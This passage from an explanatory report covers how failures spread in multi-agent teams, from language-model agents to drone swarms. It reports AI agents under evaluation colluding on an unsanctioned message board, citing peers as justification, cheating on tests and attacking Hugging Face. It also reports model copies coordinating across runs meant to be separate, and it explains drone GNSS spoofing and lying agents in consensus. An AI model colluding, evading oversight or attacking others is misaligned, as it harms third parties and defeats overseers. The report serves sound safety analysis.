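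The layout of the communication graph also affects how visible bias spreads. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) tested several layouts with the small model Qwen3-8B and found that dense connections limited the spread of an injected bias. The bias had far more influence when it entered at the centre of a network than at the edge. The finding on dense connections seems to conflict with the coding experiment, where a fully connected team was easier to infect than one with a bottleneck. The difference may lie in what the links carried. Full connection gave a persistent persuader in the coding team direct access to everyone, but in a team trying to reach a decision, it also lets each agent hear from many unbiased agents.

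*Corrupting Ties* also suggests that an agent may recognise an explicit bias when it comes straight from its source but miss the same bias after another agent has paraphrased it. If so, the rewording that weakened some of the self-spreading messages could make others harder to detect.

### Peers as a reason to continue

Agents can influence one another without asking for anything, because an agent that sees others doing something may take this as evidence that it is acceptable. In the most serious known case, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's own account, dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

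METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI researchers had presented some of the agents' written reasoning earlier that month at Black Hat, a security conference. In one extract that Anderson reproduces, an agent argued that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". The agents had begun to call themselves a swarm. They also used techniques that others had posted on the board, which may have let some of them join an attack they could not have carried out alone.

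The messages contained both encouragement and technical help, which influence agents differently. A useful technique makes an agent that is already willing to take part more effective, while an example might persuade one that was unwilling. We therefore cannot tell from the total number of participants how much each contributed.

The cause remains disputed. OpenAI believes that an important part was its training of subagents to work under an orchestrator, which taught models to defer to other agents. Anderson accepts that the swarm seems to have made individual failures worse, but doubts that imitation explains everything. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat on its test, so the board may have gathered agents that were already misbehaving and given them a justification for it. This could also explain why there was no sign that any agent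 had tried to report or stop the attack.

An agent that gives its peers' behavior as a reason may have been influenced by them, or may have cited them to justify a choice it would have made anyway. The number of participants is also ambiguous evidence of influence. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, so contact alone was not enough to make an agent join. Those that didn't join may have had different tasks, read different messages or arrived too late.

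Accounts also differ on what the agents wanted. Anderson describes a swarm that stayed focused on getting the answers to its evaluation, while METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked. Anderson's article appeared on the same day as METR's report and did not draw on its findings. Anderson also calls the article's claims somewhat speculative. The models had been set up to refuse fewer hacking requests than usual, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents would act this way.

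Unsanctioned coordination has been reported among Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Anderson cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate.

### The same mistake without contact

Copies of one model often make the same choice when they face the same situation. Anthropic saw this when 30 agents using the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen gave their branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, the same name. They could have chosen almost any name, and starting together gave them little opportunity to copy one another. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs gave their first story the same title.

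A shared branch name is a minor nuisance, but the same uniformity can affect more important decisions. If every relief agent independently decides that the eastern road is safest, all the lorries will end up in the same queue. This happens because the agents reason in the same way from the same information, not because they have misled one another.

Anthropic observed a similar pile-up when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This case involves both correlation and contact. The agents shared a tendency to flood the queue, but each agent's requests also made the queue worse for the others and may have led them to try harder.

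Agents can make the same choices and fail in similar ways even when they can communicate. When Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two types of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could talk to each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best over time by cooperating but can gain briefly from betrayal, the agents adopted the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

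Different machines can also fail together if they depend on the same signal. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong at which 46 drones crashed because of jamming. A spoofer can do something less obvious by moving every drone's estimated position by the same amount. If x_i and x_j are the true positions of two drones and b is the false shift, the distance and direction between them appear unchanged:

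(x_i + b) − (x_j + b) = x_i − x_j.

*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows that a spoofed swarm can keep perfect formation in the wrong place, so defences that compare the drones' positions with one another will find nothing wrong. Detecting the shift requires an outside reference, such as a landmark whose position is known. In a simulation with eight vehicles, a few trusted drones with such a reference cut the position error of the others from about 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres.

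### Telling contagion from correlation

Isolating the first faulty agent can stop a contagious failure, but it doesn't help when twenty copies of the same agent are each about to make the same mistake. Preventing that shared mistake requires a different model or an independent source of information. For this reason, Anderson recommends that systems monitoring a group of agents use a different model from the agents, preferably one from another family.

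Timing is an unreliable guide. Agents that fail one after another may simply have reached the same difficult step at different times, and a message can infect a whole team within seconds. An experiment has to control both the fault and the contact. Researchers could run many copies of the same team on the same tasks, with one member either faulty or healthy and with the links either open or cut. If F is the share of the other agents that fail, the effect of contagion is

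[F(faulty, open) − F(healthy, open)] − [F(faulty, cut) − F(healthy, cut)].

Suppose 30% of the other agents fail when in contact with a faulty agent, and 10% fail in each of the other three conditions. Contagion then accounts for 20 percentage points. If 30% fail in all four conditions, the faulty agent has made no difference. The second bracket should be close to zero, because a faulty agent cannot affect teammates it cannot reach. A value clearly different from zero would suggest a hidden channel, which is a real possibility after the Hugging Face incident.

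The runs with cut links also show whether the agents' failures are correlated. If each of two isolated agents fails on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both will fail on about 1% of tasks. If both fail on 8%, their failures have a common cause. Repeating the test with two different models would show whether that cause is the model or the tasks, some of which may be hard for any agent.

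Some studies come close to this design. In SwarmFuzz, the same missions ended without a collision when nobody spoofed the target drone, so the spoofing caused the crashes. Papadopoulos and colleagues knew which agent had received the message first and could trace it from there. Anthropic's identical branch names are consistent with a common origin, but there is no comparison with a team of mixed models. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) proposes a general procedure for language-model teams that removes parts of a simulation to check whether an apparent influence between agents is an artefact of the simulation's design. So far it has tested five of its eleven conditions on real models.

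The Hugging Face incident had no comparison group. Researchers could create one by giving fresh copies of the models the same tasks in a sealed environment with a mock target. Some copies would find an empty message board, some a board with only technical advice, some a board where other agents reported attacking, and some a board where other agents reported refusing to attack. If the copies attacked equally often in every case, the agents' common origin would be the better explanation. If reports of attacks raised the attack rate without technical advice, that would be evidence of imitation. The board of refusals would show whether peers can also discourage an agent from attacking.

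## What happens when communication links break?

Cutting the links between agents stops harmful messages from spreading, but it also blocks useful ones. Agents that have lost contact can duplicate work or miss tasks even when none of them is faulty.

### Distance, terrain, jamming and silence

Radio signals weaken with distance, and the share of messages that get through can fall very quickly. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, included this effect in their simulations of robot teams. In their model, average received power falls with the cube of the distance d, and random fading makes each message stronger or weaker. The chance that a message arrives is then

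P = exp(−c d³),

where c depends on the transmitter and the receiver. If 90% of messages get through at 1 kilometre, 43% get through at 2 kilometres and only 6% at 3.

Terrain can block a signal at almost any distance, and jammers, which are common in war, drown signals in noise. A team can also lose many links at once when it loses a relay. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a high-flying aircraft that maintains a communication link with quadcopters inspecting the ground below. If the aircraft fails and the quadcopters have no other relay, they all lose that link. Some teams stop transmitting on purpose so that an adversary can't detect their signals.

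A broken link may still deliver some messages but lose others, or deliver them too late to be useful. It may also work in only one direction. Jamming interferes with receivers, so a drone near the jammer may receive nothing while its own messages still reach the team. The rest of the team might not notice the problem until the drone failed to answer.

Contact can also come and go, as when a drone passes behind a ridge on every circuit. Agents may still reach agreement if the length of the gaps is limited. A convergence result in *An exponential-rate consensus-based algorithms for estimation from relative measurements* (2026) uses the condition that every agent transmits at least once in any τ consecutive time steps, for some fixed τ.

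### Six drones in a line and in a ring

Node connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose loss would split the communication graph. Suppose six drones form a line across the valley and each can reach only the drones next to it. Losing any one of the four inner drones splits the line, so its node connectivity is 1. If the drones form a ring instead, messages can go the other way round after one loss. Splitting the ring takes two losses, so its node connectivity is 2. Nine of the fifteen possible pairs would split it. The other six are pairs of neighbours, and losing two neighbours leaves the remaining four drones connected in a line.

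Algebraic connectivity, λ₂, measures how well connected the graph is as a whole. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's number of links on the diagonal, −1 wherever two agents share a link, and zeros elsewhere. A positive λ₂ means that a path exists between any two agents, and a higher value means faster consensus (*Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems*, 2026).

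Suppose each drone has its own estimate x_i of the water level and continuously moves it towards its neighbours' estimates:

dx_i/dt = Σ (x_j − x_i), summed over the neighbours j of drone i.

All the estimates approach the team's average. *Optimization of convergence rate via algebraic connectivity* (2019) shows that the slowest-shrinking part of the disagreement is proportional to e^(−λ₂t). For N drones, λ₂ is 2 − 2cos(π/N) in a line and 2 − 2cos(2π/N) in a ring. The ring formula is a special case of a result in *Minimal Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Abelian Groups* (2026).

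| Layout | Node connectivity | Algebraic connectivity | Time for the slowest disagreement to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six drones in a line | 1 | 0.27 | 17.2 |
| Six drones in a ring | 2 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| The same ring after losing one drone | 1 | 0.38 | 12.1 |
| Sixteen drones in a ring | 2 | 0.15 | 30.2 |

The unit of time depends on how fast the drones adjust their estimates. The six-drone ring stays connected after losing a drone, but averaging then takes more than twice as long. The sixteen-drone ring has the same node connectivity as the six-drone ring but averages much more slowly.

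More links do not always make averaging faster. *Stochastic versus deterministic consensus dynamics on graphs* (2019) compares an evenly connected graph with one in which a single link joins two clusters. The second graph has more links in total but lower algebraic connectivity.

These rates apply when every message arrives. In some averaging methods, an agent subtracts part of its value and sends that part to a neighbour. If the message is lost, the team's total falls, and the agents may all agree on an average that is too low. The method in *Newton-Raphson Consensus under asynchronous and lossy communications for peer-to-peer networks* (2017) handles this by tracking the amounts that agents have sent but their neighbours have not received.

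### How a partition unfolds

The drones in the line are numbered 1 to 6. At 10:00 they all have the same records. Drone 3 is taking supplies to roof A, drone 2 is taking supplies to roof B, and the depot has eight packages left. At 10:05 drone 3 crashes, leaving drones 1 and 2 on one side and drones 4, 5 and 6 on the other.

Each group's information about the other starts to go out of date. A drone flying at 10 metres per second can be 3 kilometres from its last reported position after five minutes.

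By 10:10 both groups have noticed that drone 3 is silent. Each assigns roof A to one of its own members, so drones 1 and 4 both collect a package and set off. Drone 2 then turns back with a failing battery. Drone 6 is free to take over roof B, but its records still show drone 2 on the way, so it stays where it is.

Contact returns at 10:20. One group has recorded drone 1 as supplying roof A, and the other has recorded drone 4. Each group has also taken one package from the depot and recorded that seven remain, so their counts agree, but only six packages are left.

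Keeping the most recent entry would not correct the count. If each drone had kept a list of withdrawals, they could correct it by combining the two lists. The combined list would also reveal the duplicate delivery, but too late to prevent the unnecessary flight.

### Keeping track of teammates with few messages

A team that is trying to avoid detection has to cope with stale information even when its links work. Kinsler, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Agent swarms*, modelled agents that have to share their locations while transmitting as little as possible. Each agent a has a belief about the location of each other agent b, with an accuracy Φ_ab between 0 and 1. Agents aim their messages, so a message is more likely to miss if the sender's belief is poor. In a simplified version with a continuous flow of information,

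dΦ_ab/dt = −γ(Φ_ab − Φ_m) + α L Φ_ba (1 − Φ_ab).

The first term describes forgetting, in which accuracy decays without messages at rate γ towards Φ_m, the chance of finding b by luck. The second term describes the effect of messages from b, which depends on how often b transmits (α), how good the link is (L) and how accurately b can aim at a (Φ_ba). If b loses track of a, b's messages start to miss. Agent a's belief about b then decays, and a's replies start to miss too.

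When conditions are the same in both directions, accuracy settles at a level that depends on r = γ/(αL). With a 10% chance of finding a teammate by luck, 80% accuracy requires r to be about 0.23, and 90% requires about 0.11. Agents therefore have to transmit about twice as often to get from 80% to 90%, and in the model each transmission adds to the risk of detection. If an hour of messages carries a 10% risk, twice as many messages carry a 19% risk.

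An agent learns nothing by transmitting, so the safest choice for each agent is to stay silent and listen. But if every agent does this, none of them receives any messages, and the swarm can no longer act coherently.

Kinsler and colleagues then simulated 20 agents sending separate messages. Under one tactic, an agent stopped contacting any teammate that had not reported hearing from it recently. When many of the links were unusable, the tactic greatly reduced transmissions with little effect on performance in the medium term. But agents never retried an abandoned link, and even a good link eventually lost several messages in a row by chance. In the tests with the fastest forgetting, agents had abandoned every link after about 30,000 time steps. Occasional messages to random teammates delayed this decline but did not stop it.

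The model leaves out movement through space, and its agents cannot pass on information about a third agent, so its numbers are not predictions for real drones. The tactic's weakness could still affect any team that abandons poor links and never retests them.

### Auctions with missing messages

Many robot teams divide work by auction. Robots bid for each task, often based on how far they would have to travel, and the best bid wins. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) compared six types of auction in simulation and also experimented with real quadrotors. Many of the auctions performed similarly when communication was perfect but degraded in different ways as communication got worse.

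In their set-up, the auctioneer visits a location itself if the winning robot does not acknowledge the award. If the award arrives but the acknowledgement goes missing, both robots go. When each message has an independent probability p of going missing, the chance of this happening for a given award is

p(1 − p).

The risk peaks at 25%, when half of all messages are lost. It falls when links are worse, because the award itself rarely arrives and the auctioneer does the job alone. Acknowledging the acknowledgement would not solve the problem, since that message could be lost too. Otte and colleagues found that repeating earlier results in later rounds was an easy way to improve multi-round auctions.

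Lott and Honary tested methods without a central auctioneer. In one experiment, four simulated robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before setting off. An allocation was viable if every target appeared on exactly one robot's route, and stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts.

| Method | How the robots divide the targets | Perfect links: viable / stable | Half of messages missing: viable / stable |
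|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | They bid for targets and build them into routes | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| PI | They compare how much each target adds to a route | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| DGA | They develop and exchange plans for the whole team | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |
| HIPC | They predict one another's plans and resolve conflicts | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DMCHBA | Each runs the same calculation for the whole team | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

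Message loss could not affect DMCHBA here because its robots sent no messages about the allocation. They all started with identical information about positions and targets and ran the same calculation, so they got the same answer. Identical information probably helped HIPC too.

When the robots replanned as they moved, they could make progress without agreeing on a complete plan, and the ranking changed. DGA had almost never produced a viable plan in advance when half of the messages were missing, but during missions it had the shortest average completion time, measured by the longest route any robot travelled. That average rose from 21.9 steps with perfect links to 24.4 with 40% of messages missing, or about 11%.

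Disagreement still caused some wasted trips. When Lott and Honary set the methods to minimise total travel, missions with poor links averaged 1.15 duplicate visits with DGA and 3.41 with PI. Robots removed a target from their lists only after visiting it or receiving a report that a teammate was there, so missing messages mostly caused duplicate visits rather than missed targets. A team that removes tasks as soon as someone claims them would be more likely to leave some undone. The simulation exempted collision warnings from message loss, so it does not show how poor communication affects the risk of a crash.

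Planning further ahead can make auctions more vulnerable to lost messages. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), packet loss increased total travel under ACBBA by 19.7% when robots planned one target ahead and by 64.7% when they planned twelve. Planning twelve ahead gave the least travel with perfect links, but planning two ahead gave the least under packet loss. One reason may be that a robot outbid on a target under ACBBA also gives up every later target on its route. This can't be the only reason, because PI also coped worse with longer plans, even though its robots give up only the target they were outbid on.

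In another simulation, from *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), robots using an event-triggered auction completed 32,287 rescues with 30% packet loss, compared with 22,348 for another version. The event-triggered auction also did better under normal conditions, so this gap alone does not show that it copes better with packet loss.

### Wait for agreement or act alone?

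A drone that cannot reach its teammates can wait for them or act on what it knows. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, explain why no design can always avoid this choice. If communication can fail, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability for a shared record that users can read and change. Consistency means the record behaves as if there were only one copy, so a reading reflects the latest completed change. Availability means every request eventually receives a response.

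To prove this, suppose drone 1 has updated the status of roof A, and drone 4, on the other side of a partition, receives a request for that status. Drone 1 may have recorded that the roof has supplies or that it still needs them. Drone 4 receives nothing from drone 1 in either case, so it cannot tell the two cases apart however long it waits. It must either answer and risk being wrong or never answer.

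A drone team cannot choose to have no partitions, so it is misleading to summarise the theorem, as people often do, as a choice of two properties out of three, with partition tolerance as the third. The theorem does not prevent a team from having both consistency and availability while its links are working well. But if there is no limit on how long messages can take, a drone cannot tell a slow link from a partition. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that a system that behaves as if it had a single copy of its data may therefore have to delay operations until the partition heals.

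A team can keep its record consistent by allowing a group to change it only if the group contains more than half of the team. Two separate groups cannot both have a majority, so they cannot make conflicting changes. But after drone 3 crashed, one group had two of the original six drones and the other had three, so neither could have reassigned roof A under this rule.

A team can also act on old data for some decisions and wait for agreement on others. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of an airline that can sell seats using slightly old data while a plane is mostly empty, but needs more accurate data as the plane fills up. The drone groups could take packages freely from a stock of forty but wait for agreement before taking the last two. They could always record new survivor sightings, because they can combine the lists later.

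The theorem does not settle which choice is better. If two drones deliver to the same roof, the team wastes a flight. If both try to land there at the same moment, they may collide, so there is more reason to wait.

### Hold, return or continue

Before take-off, operators need to give drones rules for lost contact, because nobody can send new orders once the link has gone. The usual options are to hold position, return to base or continue the mission.

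Holding position works well if the interruption is short and teammates know where to look. It fails if the drone is behind a ridge or inside a jammed area, where it may wait until its battery runs out. A drone that returns home can get out of the jammed area but abandons its task. If it was also acting as a relay, its departure may cut off other drones, which then return home under the same rule, so a single jammer could send the whole team home. A returning drone with a false satellite position might also fly to the wrong place.

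A drone that continues can finish its task without help, but it may be working from an old plan, and the operator can't call it back. It might deliver to a roof that another drone has already supplied, or enter an area that rescue helicopters have since started using.

The rule also needs a trigger, such as five missed messages in a row. In one set of tests by Lott and Honary, a quarter of messages were lost, but the losses came in bursts. After one loss, the next message had an 85% chance of being lost too. At those rates, the chance of losing any five consecutive messages is about 13%, compared with 0.1% if losses are independent. A trigger that rarely gives false alarms when losses are scattered could therefore send drones home often when losses come in bursts.

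Language-model agents face similar choices. Suppose the agent that books lorries loses contact with the agent that tracks a hospital's medicine stocks. If the booking agent waits, the lorries stand idle. If it hands the task back to a person, that person may be asleep. If it continues, it may send medicine that the hospital no longer needs.

A rule that the whole team knows also helps teammates predict what a silent drone will do. If drones always head home after ten minutes without contact, the others can reassign a silent drone's tasks at that point. But a drone may be silent because it has crashed, so teammates cannot count on it to return.

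### Does silence make a team immune to jamming?

A team of drones is less vulnerable to jamming if it needs fewer radio messages. To reduce that need, the team can divide the valley into sectors before take-off, have every drone run the same calculation, or let drones watch their neighbours with cameras. Silent drones are also harder to detect.

DMCHBA's robots still had to share information such as their positions once they were moving, so its perfect results do not show that a team can do without communication throughout a mission. They sent about 2.1 messages for every step the team moved. They also travelled an average total of 90 steps, compared with 67 for HIPC. The missing bids are probably not the main reason for the extra travel, because DMCHBA's plans also involved more total travel when links were perfect.

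Drones running the same calculation also need nearly identical information to reach the same answer. Suppose a roof is 49 metres from drone 1 and 51 metres from drone 2, and the rule is that the closer drone goes. If drone 2 estimates that it is 5 metres closer to the roof than it really is, it calculates a distance of 46 metres and both drones go. If drone 1 instead estimates that it is 5 metres farther away than it really is, it calculates 54 metres and leaves the roof to drone 2. Drone 2 correctly calculates that drone 1 is closer, so neither goes.

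Agents that watch their neighbours with cameras avoid some of these errors, but a ridge that blocks radio will usually block the view too. Jamming can also disrupt satellite navigation, so it can affect a team that relies on satellite positions even if its agents send no messages.

The larger loss is the ability to exchange new information. A drone that cannot communicate cannot report a survivor outside its sector or receive an order to stop. If six drones each search a sixth of the valley and one crashes at the start, its sector goes unsearched and the others don't know.

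One compromise is to assign each drone a sector in advance and have it send short reports at set times. If a drone missed two reports, its neighbours could search its sector too. A jammer that blocked all the reports could still cause duplicate searches, so each drone would need to finish its own sector before searching another.

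## How does conflicting information arise and travel?

Drones with working links can still form a false picture of the valley. Their reports may contradict one another, and the usual ways of reconciling them can spread a mistake to the whole team.

### Honest disagreement and deception

Uncompromised drones can still send conflicting reports because of measurement error, different viewpoints or old data. Suppose two drones locate the same survivor, each with a standard error of 10 metres. If their errors are independent, the gap between the two reports has a standard error of about 14 metres, so it will exceed 20 metres about one time in six. A drone north of a house may count three people on the roof while a drone to the south counts one, because a chimney hides the others. Old data can cause much larger gaps in reported position, since a survivor on a raft may drift 300 metres in the five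 minutes after the first sighting.

A deceiver chooses an error for its effect on the receiver, and the false report can remain what Imani and Lan call "locally plausible". A deceiver can also mislead a team by withholding or delaying true information. For example, a captured drone could delay reporting a sighting of the raft by five minutes, which would look like a slow link.

Small lies can have large effects when the receiver is close to changing its decision. If lorries can ford a road in up to 50 centimetres of water and the true depth is 48, a report of 52 is enough to close the road. Few receivers would find a 4-centimetre error suspicious.

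To judge whether a sender is deceptive, a receiver can compare how likely the report would be in each case:

odds of deception after the report = odds before × P(report | deception) / P(report | honesty).

If an honest drone and a deceptive one are equally likely to send a report, the receiver learns nothing about the sender from it. A less plausible lie is stronger evidence that the sender is deceptive, so a deceiver has a reason to keep its lies small.

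Suppose the drones flag any two reports of the same survivor that are more than 36 metres apart. Two honest drones would differ by that much in about one comparison in a hundred. If a deceiver added 20 metres to each of its readings, its reports would be flagged in only about 13% of comparisons. Averaging the difference between two drones' reports over 25 survivors would reveal the constant shift, because the average for honest drones has a standard error of about 3 metres. But it would not show which drone was wrong, or whether the cause was an attacker or a fault such as a magnetised screw.

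### Counting the same evidence twice

Contradictory reports show the receiver that something is wrong, but matching reports can come from a single observation without any such sign.

Suppose drones A and B each estimate how far along the river a survivor is. Their estimates are independent, and each has a variance of 4. Variance is the square of the standard error, so each drone's standard error is 2 metres. A sends its estimate to B, and B fuses the two by adding the inverses of their variances:

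1/P = 1/4 + 1/4, so P = 2.

This is correct. B then sends the result back to A. If A treats it as a new, independent report and fuses it with its own estimate, it calculates

1/P = 1/4 + 1/2, so P = 1.33.

A now claims a variance of 1.33, although nobody has looked at the survivor again and the evidence supports a variance no lower than 2. A has counted its own observation twice, once directly and once as part of B's message. Its estimate is also slightly worse than the one B sent, because it gives A's observation two-thirds of the weight and B's one-third, which makes the true variance 2.22.

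The gap between the claimed and true variance grows if the drones keep exchanging results. After ten fusions, the claimed variance is below 0.03, while the true variance is still about 2.1. Suppose a third drone, C, then provides an independent estimate with a variance of 4. C's estimate should get about a third of the weight, but it gets less than 1%, so new observations barely change the team's estimate.

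Evidence can also return to an agent by less obvious routes. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists several reasons robots' estimates may be correlated, including shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and relayed information. Language-model agents can have the same problem. For example, two relief agents that both list the eastern bridge as closed may have read the same road report.

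One remedy is to record which observations have gone into each estimate, but these records can take too much memory and computing time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents exchange only the new part of their information where possible, meaning the difference between what they measured and what they expected. It also recommends checking whether actual errors match the stated variances. After their ten fusions, A and B would expect the squared gap between their estimate and C's to average about 4, but it would actually average about 6. Enough such comparisons would show that A and B were overconfident.

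### Covariance intersection

Often nobody knows how much evidence two estimates share. In 1997 Julier and Uhlmann introduced a cautious way of combining them, called covariance intersection. For estimates x_A and x_B with variances P_A and P_B, it gives

1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B,

x = P [ω x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) x_B/P_B].

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the receiver normally chooses the value that minimizes the resulting uncertainty. Because the two weights add up to 1, evidence present in both estimates counts only once.

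When B's fused estimate comes back to A, A's variance is 4 and B's is 2. The smallest possible P is 2, at ω = 0, so A adopts B's estimate. A's new variance of 2 is exactly what the evidence supports.

Covariance intersection overstates uncertainty when the estimates really are independent. In the first exchange, B had two independent estimates, each with a variance of 4. Combining them as independent estimates would have given a variance of 2, but covariance intersection gives P = 4 for every value of ω, so B could not report a lower variance after receiving A's observation. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a similar example with two estimates of variance 1. With ten independent drones, the team would still report a variance of 4 when the true variance could be as low as 0.4. It might then send another drone to confirm a position that it already knew well enough.

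Covariance intersection can still improve precision in two dimensions if the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one drone's position estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 16 from north to south, and another's has the reverse. The method gives a variance of about 1.9 in both directions, compared with 0.94 if the drones could assume that their estimates were independent. The maritime system uses it to combine its drones' estimates of the positions of obstacles at sea.

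*State Estimation* (2026) criticises covariance intersection as pessimistic because it cannot exploit independent information. But *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that the method gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. This does not necessarily hold for three or more. To get a tighter bound with two, a team has to learn something about the evidence the estimates share.

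Covariance intersection also depends on agents reporting their variances honestly. If a deceiver sends A a false position with a stated variance of 0.01, the method chooses ω so that A adopts the false position entirely. Ordinary fusion is hardly any better, since it gives the false position over 99% of the weight.

### How averaging spreads a lie

Plain averaging ignores stated variances, so a deceptive agent cannot gain weight by claiming to be precise, but the agent can still dominate the average by repeating the same value.

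Suppose four agents are estimating how many people are stranded in a village. Three honest agents hold 8, 10 and 12. The fourth always reports 100. In each round, every honest agent replaces its value with the average of all four:

(8 + 10 + 12 + 100)/4 = 32.5,

(32.5 + 32.5 + 32.5 + 100)/4 ≈ 49.4.

The gap to 100 shrinks by a quarter in each round, so after k rounds the honest agents hold

100 − 90 × 0.75^k.

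They reach 95 after ten rounds and come within 1 of the liar's value after sixteen. Their original counts do not affect the value they end up with.

The honest agents all hold the same value from the first round on, so their agreement doesn't show that the process is working. By the third round, that value is 62. If an honest newcomer then joined with a count of 10 people, its value would be further from the group's than the liar's is, and a rule that rejected the most extreme value would reject the newcomer.

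Adding honest agents only slows the process down. With nineteen honest agents and one liar, the same calculation takes 88 rounds to come within 1 of the false value.

The takeover happens because the honest agents give up their own observations while the liar keeps repeating its number. If they averaged only once, the lie would still raise their estimate from 10 to 32.5, but no further. If they kept averaging but gave half of the weight to their original counts in every round, they would settle at 27, 28 and 29. The error would be much smaller than 90, but the agents would no longer agree completely. Filters that discard extreme values before averaging can also limit a liar's influence.

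### Robots on a black and white floor

Researchers often study this problem with robots on a floor of black and white tiles. Each robot sees only the floor beneath it, and the swarm must agree on the share of white tiles or on which colour is more common. The task simplifies jobs such as measuring pollution over a wide area.

Faulty sensors can mislead such a swarm without any deception. If a sensor reads each colour correctly with probability b and the true share of white tiles is f, the share that the robot sees as white is, on average,

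h = b f + (1 − b)(1 − f).

With b = 0.8 and f = 25%, the robot sees 35% white. If it knows b, it can calculate the true 25%. But if dust lowers b to 0.7 and the robot doesn't know, it sees 40% white and calculates 33%. A swarm with equally dusty sensors would agree on 33%, so comparing the robots' estimates would not reveal the error.

*Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022) studied swarms in which every robot had inaccurate sensors. *BayesCPF* (2025) points out that this earlier method assumed the robots knew their sensors' flaws and that those flaws stayed the same, and it extends the problem to sensors that get worse during the mission.

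The effect of deliberate lies depends partly on how the robots combine their reports. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, simulated 20 robots on a floor that was 75% white. Up to seven of them always reported that it was 0% white. With plain averaging, a single liar increased the honest robots' error by a median of more than 10 percentage points in runs of 1,000 seconds. The honest robots had not reached 0% by then, but the whole swarm could agree on no other value. A filter that discarded extreme values worked with a few liars, but its error rose quickly with more than three.

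These simulations also exposed a risk that an operator who recovers only one robot from a mission will get a liar and read its false value as the swarm's result. With one liar among 20 robots, this would happen 5% of the time.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, found similar evidence with physical robots. They had 24 robots estimate how much of a floor was white. The true share was 25%, but zero, three, six or nine of the robots, depending on the trial, always reported 0%. When the researchers pooled all the readings without a filter, the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of faulty robots. With six, it exceeded 6.5 percentage points. This is close to the 6.25 points expected from arithmetic, since six zeros among 24 reports reduce an average of 25% to 18.75%. The researchers pooled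 the readings only once, so the faulty robots could not keep pulling the others towards zero.

When the swarm instead rejected reports too far from its current estimate, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, even with nine liars. The swarm took longer to settle because it had fewer usable reports.

The filter also rejected reports from some honest robots that had seen too little of the floor. If a quarter of the tiles are white and a robot has seen only eight tiles at random, there is a 10% chance that all eight were black. The robot would then honestly report 0% white, as the liars did. After 40 tiles, the chance of seeing only black is about one in 100,000, so a robot that still reports 0% is much more suspicious.

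The agents that sent false information in this experiment used crude methods, and Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter agents could get around their filter. The floor also never changed, so old readings remained valid. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work of this kind was tailored to particular tasks, and they propose a more general framework that is not limited to one type of observation.

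In *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022) simulated 100 agents that had to decide which colour was more common. The malicious agents always broadcast the wrong answer. As their share rose from 0% to 90%, accuracy fell surprisingly little, by 13 to 15%.

This result probably reflects where the agents started more than how well they resisted lies. The malicious agents started next to one another, as did the honest ones, and each agent could communicate only with agents on the surrounding tiles. The swarm reached its decision before the two groups had mixed much. In a well-mixed swarm with 90% malicious agents, an honest agent would probably receive far more false messages than true ones, and averaging them would lead it to the wrong answer. Wise and colleagues suggest the same explanation and expect that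 mixing the agents from the start would do more damage.

They also tested a rule that weighted each message by how well it fitted the opinions an agent had already received, but it did not perform significantly differently from fixed weights. If most of the messages an agent has received are false, giving more weight to new messages that agree with them can strengthen the error.

### One lying scout and one hidden fact

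Language-model agents often exchange statements that they cannot average, so they have to decide which to believe. Anthropic tested this in two further experiments on its Claude models.

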